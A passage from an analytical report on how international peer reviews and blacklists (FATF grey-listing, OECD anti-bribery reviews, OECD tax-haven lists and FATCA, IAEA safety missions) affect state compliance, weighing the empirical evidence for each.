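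The study passes some demanding checks. Lagarda and Verastegui gave countries false listing dates, chosen from other FATF meetings, and repeated this 500 times. The real falls in inflows were outside the middle 99 per cent of the results from the false dates. Oil prices and American interest rates did not jump at the listing dates, and inflows partly recovered when countries left the list, so a worldwide shock is an unlikely explanation.

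There are also reasons for doubt. In the first method, the effect on bank inflows was negative but insignificant without economic controls, as in several older studies, and became significant only as controls were added. Missing data are again a problem, though a milder one than in Morse's regression. The study's table names 86 jurisdictions listed since 2000, and barely half of them had enough data to include. The table also combines the present list with the first one, which ran from 2000 to 2006 and worked quite differently. When the researchers left out countries listed more than once, only 13 listings remained for bank inflows, and the fall shrank to 1.02 per cent and was only weakly significant. For bank outflows at the listing date, the text gives a rise while the detailed tables show a fall, though neither is significant. The bank records are proprietary, which will make it hard for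 anyone to recheck this paper's results as Case-Ruchala and Nance did Morse's.

Quarterly data are also coarser than the method needs. The FATF usually announces its June decisions late in the month, so a country listed in June is on the list for almost none of that quarter, yet the method counts the whole quarter as "after". Daily or weekly payment records would show whether the drop came before or after the announcement. Another event in the same three months, such as a credit-rating downgrade, could also have caused a quarterly drop.

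On balance, the 2026 estimates are the best available, and they are compatible with the null results. If a country owes foreign banks 20 per cent of its GDP and listing reduces new bank loans by 2 per cent of GDP over a year, its debt to those banks ends up a tenth smaller than it would have been. The 2024 replication was not precise enough to distinguish a fall of that size from zero. Listing most likely causes a modest loss that is hard to detect in most countries, and larger losses in a few.

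### Who pays

Poorer countries seem to bear most of the cost. Lagarda and Verastegui found that in developing and emerging economies, bank inflows fell by 2.1 per cent of quarterly GDP and capital inflows by 2.5 per cent. The estimates for advanced economies were about half as large and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Countries that trade more or are more open to foreign capital also lost more.

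Grey-listing may also reduce public funding. De Koker, Howell and Morris (2023) found that listed countries received less official aid and less lending from international development banks. The evidence on aid is shaky, since Case-Ruchala and Nance found a similar fall in World Bank aid with one method but not with a better one. If the finding on aid is right, some of the countries that most need help to build a working financial police would get less help because they lack one.

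Closed bank accounts do the most harm in very small places. In a 2015 World Bank survey, 75 per cent of large global banks said they had withdrawn from some correspondent relationships. Caribbean countries that once had four or five international banks may now have only one, which can charge more because customers have no alternative. Morse says that for a time no foreign bank was willing to serve Nauru or Vanuatu. Besides the list, she blames stricter rules on bank capital after the 2008 financial crisis and the general cost of checking customers. The FATF has since told banks to weigh each customer's risk rather than drop whole countries, but it cannot make them keep accounts that lose money.

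Lagarda and Verastegui could not separate lawful money from illicit money. Some of the missing inflows may be laundered funds that went elsewhere, in which case part of the measured cost is a success. They argue that the falls are too large for this to be the whole explanation, because bank transfers, foreign investment and currency trading mostly serve lawful business. They also could not see payments that moved to money-transfer shops or cryptocurrencies. If customers switched to these, the country lost less than the measured fall, but the authorities can now track the money less well.

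So the costs fall on exporters, families waiting for money from abroad and firms that need foreign loans, few of whom had any say in the laws that the FATF objected to. The officials who did have a say are affected by the listing mainly when these people complain. These estimates make the FATF's 2024 decision to spare most of the poorest states easier to defend, because the threat of listing is probably most damaging in the countries least able to respond to it.

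### Whether a small penalty is enough

Economists struggle to find a cost from listing, yet governments hurry to change their laws. Case-Ruchala and Nance argue that governments do this because they believe the cost is real. A German finance ministry official told Nance that the lists were critical because they made governments fear financial harm. When Nance asked for an example of such harm, the official replied, "It's simply believed." In the 2024 version of their paper, Case-Ruchala and Nance call the list a "rational myth", a sociological term for a procedure that organisations adopt because it looks efficient and that few people ever test. They compare it to OPEC, the group of oil-producing countries, which governments treat as able to set the world oil price despite good evidence that it cannot.

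Belief probably explains part of the haste, but even a small penalty can be a good reason to pass a law. For the $100 billion economy, the lowest estimate of missing inflows is $325 million a quarter, or $1.3 billion over a year. If the real harm is only a tenth of that, $130 million, and the government sees a one-in-four chance of being listed, the expected loss is still more than $30 million, far more than it costs to draft a statute. That loss may not be enough to bring about a reform that threatens powerful people. A president who would have to let prosecutors go after his own donors may prefer to let other people lose the $30 million. This would explain why listed countries, such as South Africa, pass laws quickly and take much longer over prosecutions, and it fits Downs and colleagues' argument that deeper promises need heavier penalties.

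National totals can also hide large losses for the banks that lobby the government. If two or three local banks lose their dollar correspondent accounts, the country's inflows may barely move, because customers will switch to a rival that has kept its accounts. The banks that lost theirs will still press the finance minister for reform. In that case market enforcement would be real, but studies of national totals would miss it. Records of which banks lost correspondent accounts, and which of them then pressed for reform, would test this better than another regression on national capital flows.

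A government might also want these laws to protect itself from the damage money laundering does, a motive that Nershi (2024), in *Estimating Money Launderings Costs*, contrasts with international pressure. Self-protection may explain why many countries acted at all, but it does not explain why the listed ones acted faster.

If the fear of grey-listing were only a myth, one would expect it to fade in countries that had been listed and found it bearable. There is no sign of this in Lagarda and Verastegui's table, where fifteen countries have joined and left the list twice since 2008. Nine, including Turkey, Morocco and Sri Lanka, got off faster the second time, and six, including Panama and the Philippines, took longer. The comparison is rough because the second action plans were different and often required results as well as laws, which should have slowed countries down.

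## The OECD's reviews of foreign-bribery laws

Governments fear that banks will react to the FATF's grey list, though the actual reaction may be small. The OECD's reviews of foreign-bribery laws don't carry that threat, because the reviewers keep no list and impose no fines. A bad report therefore matters only if officials, campaigners, journalists or other governments act on it.

The reviews exist because no exporting country wants to be the only one to give up bribery. In 1977 the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act made it a crime for American companies to bribe foreign officials. American exporters then had to compete with companies whose governments still let them pay bribes abroad. According to *Nonstate Actors and Compliance with International Agreements* (Jensen and Malesky 2017), Congress told the president in 1988 to negotiate with other OECD members about foreign bribery, and the Anti-Bribery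 Convention followed in 1997. Each party promises to punish its own companies and citizens for bribing officials abroad. Under Article 5, national economic interest, relations with another state and the identity of the accused must not influence a case.

Ukraine became the 47th party to the convention in December 2026, when it completed the procedure to join (Mukhina, 2026, *Ukraine joins OECD anti-bribery pact*). Together the 47 countries produce over two-thirds of world exports, according to the OECD's *5 key data insights* (2026).

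### How a review works

Every party to the Anti-Bribery Convention must undergo review by the Working Group on Bribery, which includes all the parties. Two other countries provide the examiners for each review. Under the OECD's rules for the third phase of reviews, each country also helps to examine two others and pays the expenses of the experts it sends.

The reviews have become more demanding with each phase. In Phase 1, examiners compare the wording of a country's law with the convention. In Phase 2, they ask whether the authorities are equipped to apply that law. Phase 3, which began in 2010, turned to enforcement, and examiners looked at how prosecutors had handled individual cases. Phase 4 continues the focus on enforcement with questions suited to each country's circumstances, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for May 2026* (2026).

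A Phase 4 review starts with a questionnaire. The examiners then visit the country for two to four days and meet companies, campaign groups and academics as well as officials. The OECD issues an open call for outsiders who want to take part. After the visit, the examiners draft a report with the OECD's staff, and the whole Working Group debates it. According to the OECD's *Working Group on Bribery*, the Group decides by "consensus minus one", so the country under review can argue about a report but can't block it. The OECD publishes the result, and the country must report back in writing within 24 months.

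When a country does little, the OECD Working Group on Bribery can write to its ministers, issue a press release, send a delegation or repeat the review. The Group's *Public Summary Record* (2025) for its March meeting gives typical examples. The Group decided to write to the justice ministers of Norway and Spain, judged Poland's action plan insufficient, and invited Denmark's ambassador to the next meeting because the Danish reports were late. Drago Kos, who chaired the Group for years, acknowledged that "we cannot literally force them to do anything".

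The OECD has more leverage over countries that want to join it, because new members must accede to the Anti-Bribery Convention. Ukraine's foreign minister called Ukraine's accession to it a milestone on the way to OECD membership. A country has much less to lose from a bad review once it has joined the OECD.

### Britain and the Saudi inquiry

The Working Group's best-known success is the British Bribery Act of 2010. When Britain ratified the convention in 1998, its bribery laws dated from 1889 to 1916, and the Group found them inadequate at its first review. Parliament extended them to foreign officials in 2001. The Law Commission, which advises the government on law reform, had wanted to replace them since 1998, but a parliamentary committee criticised a 2003 draft bill, which never became law.

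In 2004 the Serious Fraud Office began investigating whether BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, had bribed Saudi officials to win aircraft contracts. BAE denied it. The office dropped the inquiry on 14 December 2006, and ministers said that Saudi Arabia had threatened to stop cooperating against terrorism. Saudi Arabia was also negotiating to buy fighter jets from BAE, which raised the question of whether economic interests had influenced the decision, in breach of Article 5.

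The Working Group expressed concern in January 2007 and decided that March to hold an extra review. In a severe report published in October 2008, it complained that Britain had still not modernised its law and had no effective way to hold companies liable. It added that foreign firms and development banks might need to check British companies more carefully, which was about as close as it could come to a market sanction. Parliament passed the Bribery Act 18 months later, in April 2010. The act created a separate offence of bribing a foreign official and made companies liable for failing to prevent bribery by people working for them.

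The order of events and the rule on companies both suggest that the report had some influence. But the Law Commission published a new draft bill in November 2008, a month after the report, and must have written most of it earlier. The scandal also brought pressure from outside the OECD. Two campaign groups, Corner House Research and the Campaign Against Arms Trade, took the Serious Fraud Office to court, won in April 2008 and lost on appeal that July. The US Justice Department opened its own investigation of BAE in 2007. In March 2010, a month before the act passed, BAE pleaded guilty in Washington to conspiring to make false statements to the American government, and paid $400 million. By then, British companies could see that weak British law would not protect them from prosecution in the United States.

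In 2012 the Working Group criticised Australia's record in similar terms, because only one of the 28 foreign-bribery referrals to its police had led to prosecutions. Australia also had a bribery scandal at the time, over contracts for printing banknotes, but it did not make companies liable for failing to prevent foreign bribery until 2024. Britain, which had a finished draft bill and whose biggest arms maker faced an American prosecution, took 18 months. The Working Group probably sped up the Bribery Act and helped to shape it, but Australia's delay suggests that the report alone could not have produced the act.

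Pressure from the OECD Working Group on Bribery did not revive Britain's inquiry into BAE's dealings with Saudi Arabia. The Serious Fraud Office never reopened it, and settled with BAE in 2010 for £30 million over a radar sale to Tanzania. Mark Pieth, who chaired the Group at the time, credits its pressure with forcing Britain and Sweden to reverse decisions to drop bribery cases, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *Transcript and Summary of Webinar on Challenges Facing the OECD Antibribery Convention* (2026), but this overstates its effect on Britain.

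### What foreign investors in Vietnam paid

New laws show only formal compliance. Jensen and Malesky studied whether companies actually bribed less in Vietnam, where investors from countries in the convention compete with investors from countries outside it.

Asking companies directly about bribery does not work, because the convention makes them more afraid to answer. Before Phase 3, about 26 per cent of firms from convention countries skipped a direct question about unofficial payments, and afterwards 33 per cent did. If the firms that skip the question are the ones that pay, reported bribery would fall even if no firm had stopped paying bribes.

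Jensen and Malesky therefore used a list question, which lets a firm admit to a bribe without anyone being able to tell. They put it in an annual business survey from 2010 to 2016. Half of the firms, chosen at random, saw three harmless things a company might do to get its business licence, such as following the instructions on a website. The other half saw the same three and a fourth, paying an informal charge to speed things up. Each firm reported only how many it had done. The average was 1.629 for the short list and 1.882 for the long one. Because the lists were assigned at random, the difference of 0.253 must come from the fourth item, which means about 25 per cent of the firms had paid.

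They then compared firms that had registered in Vietnam before 2010 with firms that registered later. Before Phase 3, firms from convention countries were slightly more likely to bribe than firms from other countries. Afterwards their bribery rate fell by nearly 20 percentage points, while the rate among firms from other countries rose. The fall came mainly from firms from the few countries that actively prosecuted foreign bribery, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. For firms from countries with weak enforcement, such as Japan and South Korea, Jensen and Malesky conjecture that fear for their reputation kept the rate from rising.

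These results are hard to reconcile. Firms from convention countries make up 59 per cent of foreign investors in Vietnam, and Japanese and South Korean firms alone make up about 44 per cent. If the Japanese and South Korean firms, roughly three-quarters of the convention group, did not change, the remaining quarter would have had to cut their bribery rate by about 80 points to lower the group's average by 20. Bribery was far less common than that would require. Either firms from the weak enforcers changed too, or the 20-point estimate is too high, which is quite possible because list questions give imprecise results for small groups.

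The question can also miss bribes paid through intermediaries. One of the harmless items was hiring a local law or consulting firm, and some companies pay bribes through such a firm, which sends a bill without details. Jensen and Malesky accept that they can't see these payments and describe their figure as a minimum. That is a fair defence of the level but a weaker one of the trend, because a company that stopped paying officials itself and hired an intermediary to do it would look as if it had reformed.

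Phase 3 also coincided with other changes in enforcement. American and German authorities had imposed record fines on the engineering company Siemens in December 2008, and Britain's new bribery act took effect in 2011. Across the convention countries, new investigations rose from 80 in the four years before Phase 3 to 150 in the four years after, but a handful of countries accounted for most of the activity. Some of their prosecutors would have been busy without any review. The Vietnamese data show at most that companies bribe less when they expect their own government to prosecute. The list experiment can't show whether the reviews raised that expectation.

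Jensen and Malesky also expect campaigners, voters and businesses to use the published reports to lobby their governments. They think companies have reason to police one another, since one firm's scandal can taint others from the same country. They take both ideas from earlier theory, and a survey about companies' own payments cannot show whether campaigners made a difference. The British case is better evidence, because campaigners there took the government to court while the Working Group was reviewing it.

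### Bribes from outside the convention

Jensen and Malesky were surprised that bribery rose among firms from other countries. In a summary for a general audience, they suggested that bribery may simply have been rising in Vietnam, that officials who could no longer get money from some investors may have demanded more from the rest, and that the convention may have driven some investors out, leaving less competition among those who remained.

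Chapman, Jensen and colleagues (2021) studied this puzzle as "regulatory leakage", in which a rule reduces some conduct among those it covers and increases it among those it doesn't. They built a game-theory model of how firms decide whether to enter a market and tested it on the Vietnamese survey. Bribery by firms outside the convention rose enough to cancel out the reduction among firms it covered, according to the Duke Center for International Development's *Did OECD Anti-Bribery Convention Increase Bribery*.

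If leakage is real, it also changes what the earlier study measured. Suppose that 25 per cent of firms in each group paid bribes before Phase 3, and that afterwards 15 per cent of convention firms and 35 per cent of the others did. Jensen and Malesky's method assumes that convention firms would otherwise have followed the same trend as the others, so it would estimate that the convention reduced bribery by 20 points. But if the convention caused the other firms' rise from 25 to 35 per cent, it reduced bribery among convention firms by only 10 points. If the two groups were the same size, the total number of firms paying bribes would not have changed.

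Nobody knows which version is more accurate, and one country's business licences are a narrow basis for judging a treaty. Even so, the remedy for leakage is to bring more exporting countries into the convention. Taiwan, China and Singapore, three of the five largest investors in Vietnam, are outside it. Indonesia, Mauritius and Thailand asked to join in 2025.

### Who prosecutes

By the end of 2024, according to the OECD's figures, the parties had convicted or sanctioned at least 752 individuals and 315 companies for foreign bribery in criminal proceedings and had imposed another 201 administrative or civil sanctions. But 16 of the 46 parties had never reported a conviction or sanction. Some of these countries joined late or have few companies that operate abroad, which may excuse them. The rest have laws against foreign bribery but have reported no convictions or sanctions after a quarter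 of a century of visits and reports.

Parties also punished fewer individuals, about 22 a year from 2022 to 2024 compared with about 30 a year from 1999 to 2021. Cases against companies made up much of the recent increase, probably because more countries now let companies settle without a trial.

Transparency International, an anti-corruption campaign group, grades countries in its series *Exporting Corruption* by how much they enforce their foreign-bribery laws relative to their share of world exports. Seven countries were in the top group in the 2018 edition, four in 2020 and only two, the United States and Switzerland, in 2022. The pandemic probably delayed some investigations, but the decline came during the Working Group's most demanding phase yet.

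As with the money-laundering lists, governments passed laws more readily than they prosecuted offenders. A government gives up little by passing a bribery law, but its country may lose jobs and contracts if it prosecutes a large exporter.

### The American pause

The convention relied heavily on the United States for enforcement. On 10 February 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to pause enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act and review how prosecutors used it. The Justice Department issued new guidelines on 9 June. Enforcement was "almost non-existent" in the first three quarters of 2025, according to WilmerHale's *FCPA Year-in-Review* (2026). The department now considers America's economic interests when it decides whether to open a bribery case, which it had not generally done before. Morrison Foerster's *Top 10 International Anti-Corruption Developments for June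 2025* (2025) contrasts this with Article 5 of the convention, which says national economic interest must not influence such decisions.

No further full review of the United States was due when the president signed his order, which exposed a weakness in the review calendar. The Working Group had completed its Phase 4 review in October 2020, praising US enforcement, and had assessed the follow-up report two years later.

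The Group could still raise the order at its regular meetings. In March 2025 American officials gave an oral update on it, other countries expressed concern, and the Group asked the United States to report again in June. It did not write to the attorney general, though at the same meeting it decided to write to ministers in Norway and Spain about slow reforms. The order was only a month old, which partly excuses the Group's caution. That September, *The Trump Administration's Enforcement of the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act* (2025), an article on the Global Anticorruption Blog, still expressed hope that having to explain itself to its peers would restrain the administration.

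The OECD's reviews don't seem to have kept the United States from reducing enforcement. *Designing Phase 5 of the OECD anti-bribery monitoring cycle* (Bonucci and Maia Daniel, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the country had visibly reduced both its bribery cases and its engagement with the Working Group on Bribery. Bonucci, the OECD's former legal director, is well placed to judge that engagement.

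American enforcement has not stopped entirely. Two former executives pleaded guilty to bribery conspiracies in May and October 2026, but prosecutors had charged one of them in 2024 and the other in 2013. In May 2026, the Justice Department moved to drop its criminal charges against the Indian businessman Gautam Adani and others over an alleged $250 million bribery scheme, saying it did not want to spend more resources on the case. The securities regulator settled a related civil case with Gautam and Sagar Adani for $18 million, without an admission of wrongdoing.

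The risk is that other governments will now be more lenient with their own exporters, since each accepted the convention on the understanding that its competitors would be bound too. There is little sign of this so far. British, French and Swiss prosecutors set up a joint taskforce in March 2025. In May 2026 Britain reached its first foreign-bribery settlement with a company in nearly five years, a £10 million penalty for the defence firm Ultra Electronics. However, that investigation began in 2018, and Bonucci and Maia Daniel note that the taskforce has no shared jurisdiction and has not produced joint cases. The OECD's counts stop at the end of 2024, so they can't yet show whether enforcement elsewhere has weakened since.

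The Working Group consulted on Phase 5 in 2026. Bonucci and Maia Daniel, who took part, want it to judge countries on their current conduct, because a lighter review for a country with a good record relaxes scrutiny just when that country may be cutting back enforcement. They also want more evidence from lawyers, journalists and campaigners, because governments supply the enforcement figures, which omit cases that nobody opened. Some participants were wary of publishing side-by-side comparisons of countries, since readers would treat them as league tables, which governments resist and can learn to game.

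The Group's next test is Italy's handling of a bribery case against the oil company Eni, which is one-third state-owned. A court acquitted Eni of bribery over a Nigerian oil field, and the prosecutor in charge of the appeal dropped it. The courts then convicted the two trial prosecutors over their handling of evidence, but Italy's highest court cleared them in June 2026. In 2025, Corner House, the group that went to court over BAE, and two other campaign groups had asked the Working Group to find Italy in breach of Article 5. The Group is due to consider the question at its meeting of 8 to 11 December 2026, according to the Global Anticorruption Blog's *December 1 Online Discussion of Forthcoming Review of Italy’s Compliance*.

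## The OECD's tax-haven lists and transparency ratings

The OECD published lists of tax havens in 2000 and 2009, and then turned to peer reviews that end in a grade. It has never published a list of countries that are lax on foreign bribery. Tax evasion is also easier to study than bribery, because central banks record how much money foreigners keep in a country's banks. Researchers can check whether that money moved after a government signed a treaty or changed a law.

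When a French household keeps money in a French bank, the bank reports the interest to the French tax office. A Swiss bank had no such duty, so the household could leave the income off its tax return. *The End of Bank Secrecy?* (Johannesen and Zucman, 2014) cites an estimate that tax havens hold about 8 per cent of the world's household financial wealth.

### A list that letters could empty

In 1998 the OECD defined a tax haven as a place that had little or no tax on financial income and also kept its rules opaque, shared no information with other tax offices, or let foreigners set up companies that did no real business there. Officials examined 47 places, and in June 2000 the OECD's report *Towards Global Tax Co-operation* named 35 of them as tax havens. The report also found dozens of "potentially harmful" tax schemes in the OECD's own member countries, including Switzerland and Luxembourg,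 but called none of those countries a tax haven.

The OECD planned to base joint sanctions on a later list, of "uncooperative" havens. A haven could stay off that list if an authorised official wrote to the OECD's secretary-general and promised to end the harmful practices by the end of 2005. Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had made their promises before June 2000, so the OECD left them off the first list as well.

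The OECD soon reduced what a haven had to promise in its commitment letter. In 2001 it extended the deadline for commitments and stopped counting companies without real business against a haven (New Zealand Inland Revenue, *OECD report tax havens released*, 2001). A haven now had to promise only transparency and the exchange of information. By April 2002, 31 had done so, and Makhlouf (2002), in *The OECD List of Unco-operative Tax Havens*, called these commitments the real success of the project. Seven havens refused and were listed as unco-operative. Nauru and Vanuatu committed in 2003, Liberia and the Marshall Islands followed in 2007, and the OECD removed Andorra, Liechtenstein and Monaco in May 2009, which emptied the list.

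The letters had little effect. A haven normally needs an agreement with another country to share information with it, and an OECD (2009) progress report gives the number each haven had signed. It lists 25 havens that had made their promises by 2003 but still fell short of the OECD's standard, 14 of which had signed none. Some promises did have an effect, since Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man had signed enough agreements to meet the standard.

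Havens had little reason to hurry, because the OECD could not impose sanctions itself and investors probably paid little attention to its lists. According to Case-Ruchala and Nance, Kudrle concluded that investors did not rely on the FATF's lists to decide where to invest, and investors had no obvious reason to treat the OECD's lists differently.

### Twelve agreements

The financial crisis left rich countries with large deficits, which gave them a reason to pursue unpaid taxes. On 2 April 2009, as the G20 leaders met in London, the OECD published a new list of 42 jurisdictions that fell short of its transparency standard. This time the list included OECD members, among them Switzerland, Austria, Belgium and Luxembourg. The G20 threatened sanctions. *The OECD Initiative on Tax Havens* (Jackson, 2010) lists the options, such as taxing payments to a haven or refusing to let companies deduct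 them as expenses. Within five days, every jurisdiction on the list had committed to the standard.

A jurisdiction left the list once it had signed 12 agreements to share tax information. The OECD's *Countering Offshore Tax Evasion* (2009) defends 12 as "a good indicator of progress" but admits that there is no hard and fast line. It also says that a haven that signed its 12 agreements with other havens would not pass, and that the OECD would review the threshold to take account of who the partners were.

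The rule produced signatures quickly. Havens signed more than 300 agreements by the end of 2009, and the jurisdictions on the April list had signed almost 500 by August 2010, according to the OECD's *Promoting Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2010). By May 2011, most of the 42 had met the standard, according to an OECD (2011) update. Signing then slowed considerably, as one would expect if many havens were signing to reach 12 agreements.

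Some of the treaty partners mattered very little. The day before the list came out, the OECD reported that the Cayman Islands had signed with seven Nordic economies, including Greenland and the Faroe Islands, which have roughly 50,000 people each. That took Cayman more than halfway to the threshold of 12. Havens also signed with one another, and these treaties made up almost a third of their 2009 total. Johannesen and Zucman think such treaties served only to reach the threshold, since a treaty between two havens does nothing for a country that is losing tax.

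In November 2009 the campaigning blog Tax Research UK argued in *The TIEA programme is failing* that the OECD should have counted the tax information exchange agreements held by countries that needed information, not by those that supplied it. By its count, which excluded haven-to-haven and Nordic agreements, France had 11, Germany six, Spain two and Italy none. India, China, Japan, Brazil and most of Africa also had none.

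Bilicka and Fuest, in *With which countries do tax havens share information?*, examined 565 agreements from 2008 to 2011 and found that, on average, havens signed more with countries to which they had stronger economic links, but still left out some important partners. For example, a haven might sign with France and Germany, meet its quota by adding Greenland, and stop before it reached Italy or India.

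### Where the deposits went

Even a treaty with the right partner was weak, because it let a tax office ask only about a named person it already had reason to suspect and prohibited "fishing expeditions" for unknown evaders. The United States made only 894 requests under its more than 80 tax treaties from 2006 to 2010, while one Swiss bank admitted it had over 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts.

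Johannesen and Zucman tested whether tax evaders reacted to the treaties anyway. The Bank for International Settlements, which collects statistics from central banks, gave them confidential quarterly figures from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. These showed how much residents of other countries held in banks in 13 havens, such as French residents' deposits in Swiss banks. The researchers compared the change in deposits after a pair of countries signed a treaty with the change in pairs that had not signed one.

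A treaty reduced deposits by about 11 per cent. Some of the deposits belonged to companies that had no reason to react, so evaders' deposits must have fallen by more. If evaders owned half of the total, as Johannesen and Zucman assume, their deposits fell by about 22 per cent (11 ÷ 0.5). That is more than many experts expected from such a weak treaty, but it still leaves most of the evaders' money in place.

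The money that left mostly went to other havens. Total deposits in tax havens stayed at around $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Each additional treaty signed by a country like France raised its residents' deposits by about 1.2 per cent in every haven that had no treaty with it, and left them unchanged in havens that did. Cyprus signed two treaties that met the standard and its deposits grew by 60 per cent, while Guernsey signed 19 and lost 15 per cent. In a taped conversation reported by French newspapers, a wealth manager advised one of the richest people in France to move undeclared money from Switzerland to Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France.

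Johannesen and Zucman tested other explanations for these movements. Deposits between banks, which have nothing to do with household tax evasion, did not respond to the treaties, so the havens that signed were probably not just losing business in general. The evidence for the shift is weaker than the evidence for the fall. When they allowed for everything that might have changed in each haven and each home country in each year, they still found the modest fall but could no longer detect the shift. They also cannot fully rule out that other events pulled money towards Hong Kong in those years.

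Swiss figures suggest that few people kept their money abroad and began to pay tax on it. In 2011 French residents earned 324 million francs in interest on Swiss accounts and chose to declare about a tenth of it, and declarations rose no faster in countries with a treaty than in countries without one. The OECD counted almost €14 billion in extra tax from offshore accounts across rich countries from 2009 to 2011. Johannesen and Zucman calculate that this would correspond to about $350 billion in disclosed assets, compared with some $6 trillion held offshore.

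Johannesen and Zucman's paper also contains a better measure than a count of 12 treaties. In some tests, they weighted each treaty by the share of a country's haven deposits that it covered, so a treaty with Switzerland counted for far more than one with Vanuatu. The OECD could have required treaties that covered, say, 90 per cent of the foreign deposits in a haven's banks, and a treaty with Greenland would then have added almost nothing. That rule would have required figures that central banks keep confidential, which may be one reason the OECD chose a number that anyone could count. But no threshold applied to each haven separately would have stopped money from moving to a haven with fewer treaties, so Johannesen and Zucman favour one agreement that covers all havens at once.

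### Graded reviews

In September 2009 the OECD rebuilt the body that had compiled these figures into the Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes, whose members review one another. It now has over 170 members, including the havens. Examiners look at a jurisdiction's laws and then, sometimes several years later, at whether it answers other countries' requests for information in practice. They then give it one of the four grades that the FATF uses for laws, from compliant to non-compliant. In a second round of reviews, under way since 2016, examiners also check whether the authorities can identify the real people behind companies and bank accounts.

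These grades are harder to game than a count of treaties because the countries that sent the requests tell the examiners whether they got useful answers. The OECD's *Enhanced Monitoring Report on the Implementation of the Standard on Transparency* (2026) reports that 53 members supplied more than 800 such comments in the latest follow-up. A haven that signs a treaty and then ignores it can therefore get a lower grade.

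Gabon signed a multilateral tax convention in 2014 but never brought it into force, so 140 potential partners cannot send it requests for tax information. Examiners rated its treaty network compliant in 2016. The OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2026) reports that they now rate both the network and the country overall non-compliant. Belize and Vanuatu moved up from partially to largely compliant in the same batch of reviews. Those upgrades mattered because the European Union keeps its own blacklist of tax jurisdictions and counts a grade below largely compliant against them.

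Few jurisdictions now receive low grades. Of the 135 that the Forum has fully reviewed since 2016, 91 per cent are in the top two grades, 6 per cent are partially compliant and 3 per cent are non-compliant, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). Jurisdictions may have become much more open, but "largely compliant" also covers a wide range of performance. Belize received that grade even though incomplete company accounts still hampered its answers to information requests in many cases.

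The Forum's follow-up results are less flattering. The OECD's *Outcomes and aggregate results* (2026) covers 217 recommendations to 39 jurisdictions. They had dealt with 69, were working on 111 and had made no progress on 29, and the examiners dropped the other eight as no longer important. Jurisdictions had dealt with 37 per cent of the recommendations on their laws and 29 per cent of those on practice. The gap between law and practice is wider than these figures suggest, because 13 of the 28 legal fixes led to a new recommendation to put the changed law into effect.

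A good grade means that a jurisdiction will answer a tax office's questions about a named person, which does not help an office that has no name to ask about. Researchers would also struggle to measure the grades' effect on deposits, because the Forum introduced them just as governments were signing treaties and moving towards automatic exchange of information.

### The 30 per cent tax

In 2010 the US Congress took a different approach with the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA). Foreign banks must report their American customers' accounts every year, whether or not anyone suspects the customer. If a bank refuses, American payers must withhold 30 per cent of certain payments to it, such as dividends and interest. The tax applies wherever the bank is, so a customer gains nothing by moving an account from Switzerland to Singapore if both banks want to invest in America.

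Many banks could not report to the United States without breaking their own countries' secrecy laws, so more than 100 governments made agreements with Washington to allow the reporting. European governments then asked for the same information about their own residents. In 2014 the OECD published the common reporting standard, under which banks report foreign customers' accounts to their own tax office, which sends the data to each customer's home country every year. Exchanges began in 2017. Havens that had spent a decade signing letters of commitment now send account data in bulk, and the threat of an automatic tax on their banks explains much of the change. Pressure from the G20 also helped, and the treaties of 2009 had already broken the principle of bank secrecy.

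Deposits fell after automatic exchange began, though estimates of how much vary widely. The economists Casi, Spengel and Stage estimated in 2020 that the common standard reduced the foreign deposits they studied in offshore centres by 11.5 per cent, hardly more than Johannesen and Zucman found for the treaties of 2009. In a 2019 OECD working paper, O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer estimated a fall of 22 per cent. They also found that foreigners' deposits in international financial centres had dropped by about a quarter since 2008, whereas the total had barely changed in the first years after the G20's list. De Simone, Lester and Markle studied Americans who hide income by investing in the US stock market through a haven. They found that such investment fell by between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion after FATCA took effect.

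Automatic exchange therefore probably did more than the lists, but these studies cover different havens and use different methods, so their percentages are not strictly comparable. Some of the missing money may also have gone into property or other assets that banks do not report.

Coverage is still incomplete, because two countries usually have to choose each other before their tax offices exchange data. The campaign group Tax Justice Network complained that many countries, including some havens, were very selective about their partners. *Is Panama really your tax haven?* (2018) estimated how much secrecy each haven supplied to 86 countries and concluded that havens try not to activate exchange with the countries they supply. The 12-agreement rule had the same weakness, though exchange now covers far more partners.

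The largest gap is the United States, which never adopted the common standard. In its FATCA agreements, it promises other countries some information, such as the interest foreigners earn on American bank accounts, but much less than it receives. For example, the agreements do not require American banks to identify the people behind a foreign-owned company. Casi and colleagues found signs that money leaving the havens was moving to the United States.

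The 30 per cent tax worked because banks cannot easily do without American markets, and for the same reason other governments have found it hard to press the United States for equal treatment. None has put a similar tax on American banks.

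## International nuclear safety missions

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that writes the main international nuclear safety standards, sends review teams only where governments invite them, so a government can avoid most nuclear safety reviews by not asking for one. The IAEA gives no grades and keeps no list of countries that fall short, and its members are free to leave its standards out of their own laws. By contrast, a country with weak tax or money-laundering rules can get a bad grade or be put on a list whether or not its government wanted a review.

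### What a mission does

The IAEA runs two main kinds of mission. An OSART (Operational Safety Review Team) visits a power plant and reviews how the company runs it, including maintenance, training, radiation protection and emergency planning. The company requests the visit through its government. An IRRS (Integrated Regulatory Review Service) mission examines the regulator. It checks whether the regulator is independent of the industry, has enough skilled staff, and can inspect plants and shut them down. IRRS missions began in 2006.

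Before an IRRS mission, the regulator uses IAEA software to assess itself against the standards and agrees with the IAEA on what the visit will cover, so the host can leave a subject out. Most of the reviewers are senior regulators from other countries. The mission to Japan in June 2007 had ten of them, from nine countries, led by the head of the French regulator. In six days they interviewed officials, reviewed the self-assessment and watched an inspection at a plant.

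An IAEA review team makes a recommendation where the country falls short of an IAEA requirement and a suggestion where it sees a less pressing improvement, and it also records good practices. In *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) to Japan* (2007), the IAEA describes the service as "neither an inspection nor an audit" and tells readers not to compare the number of recommendations between countries.

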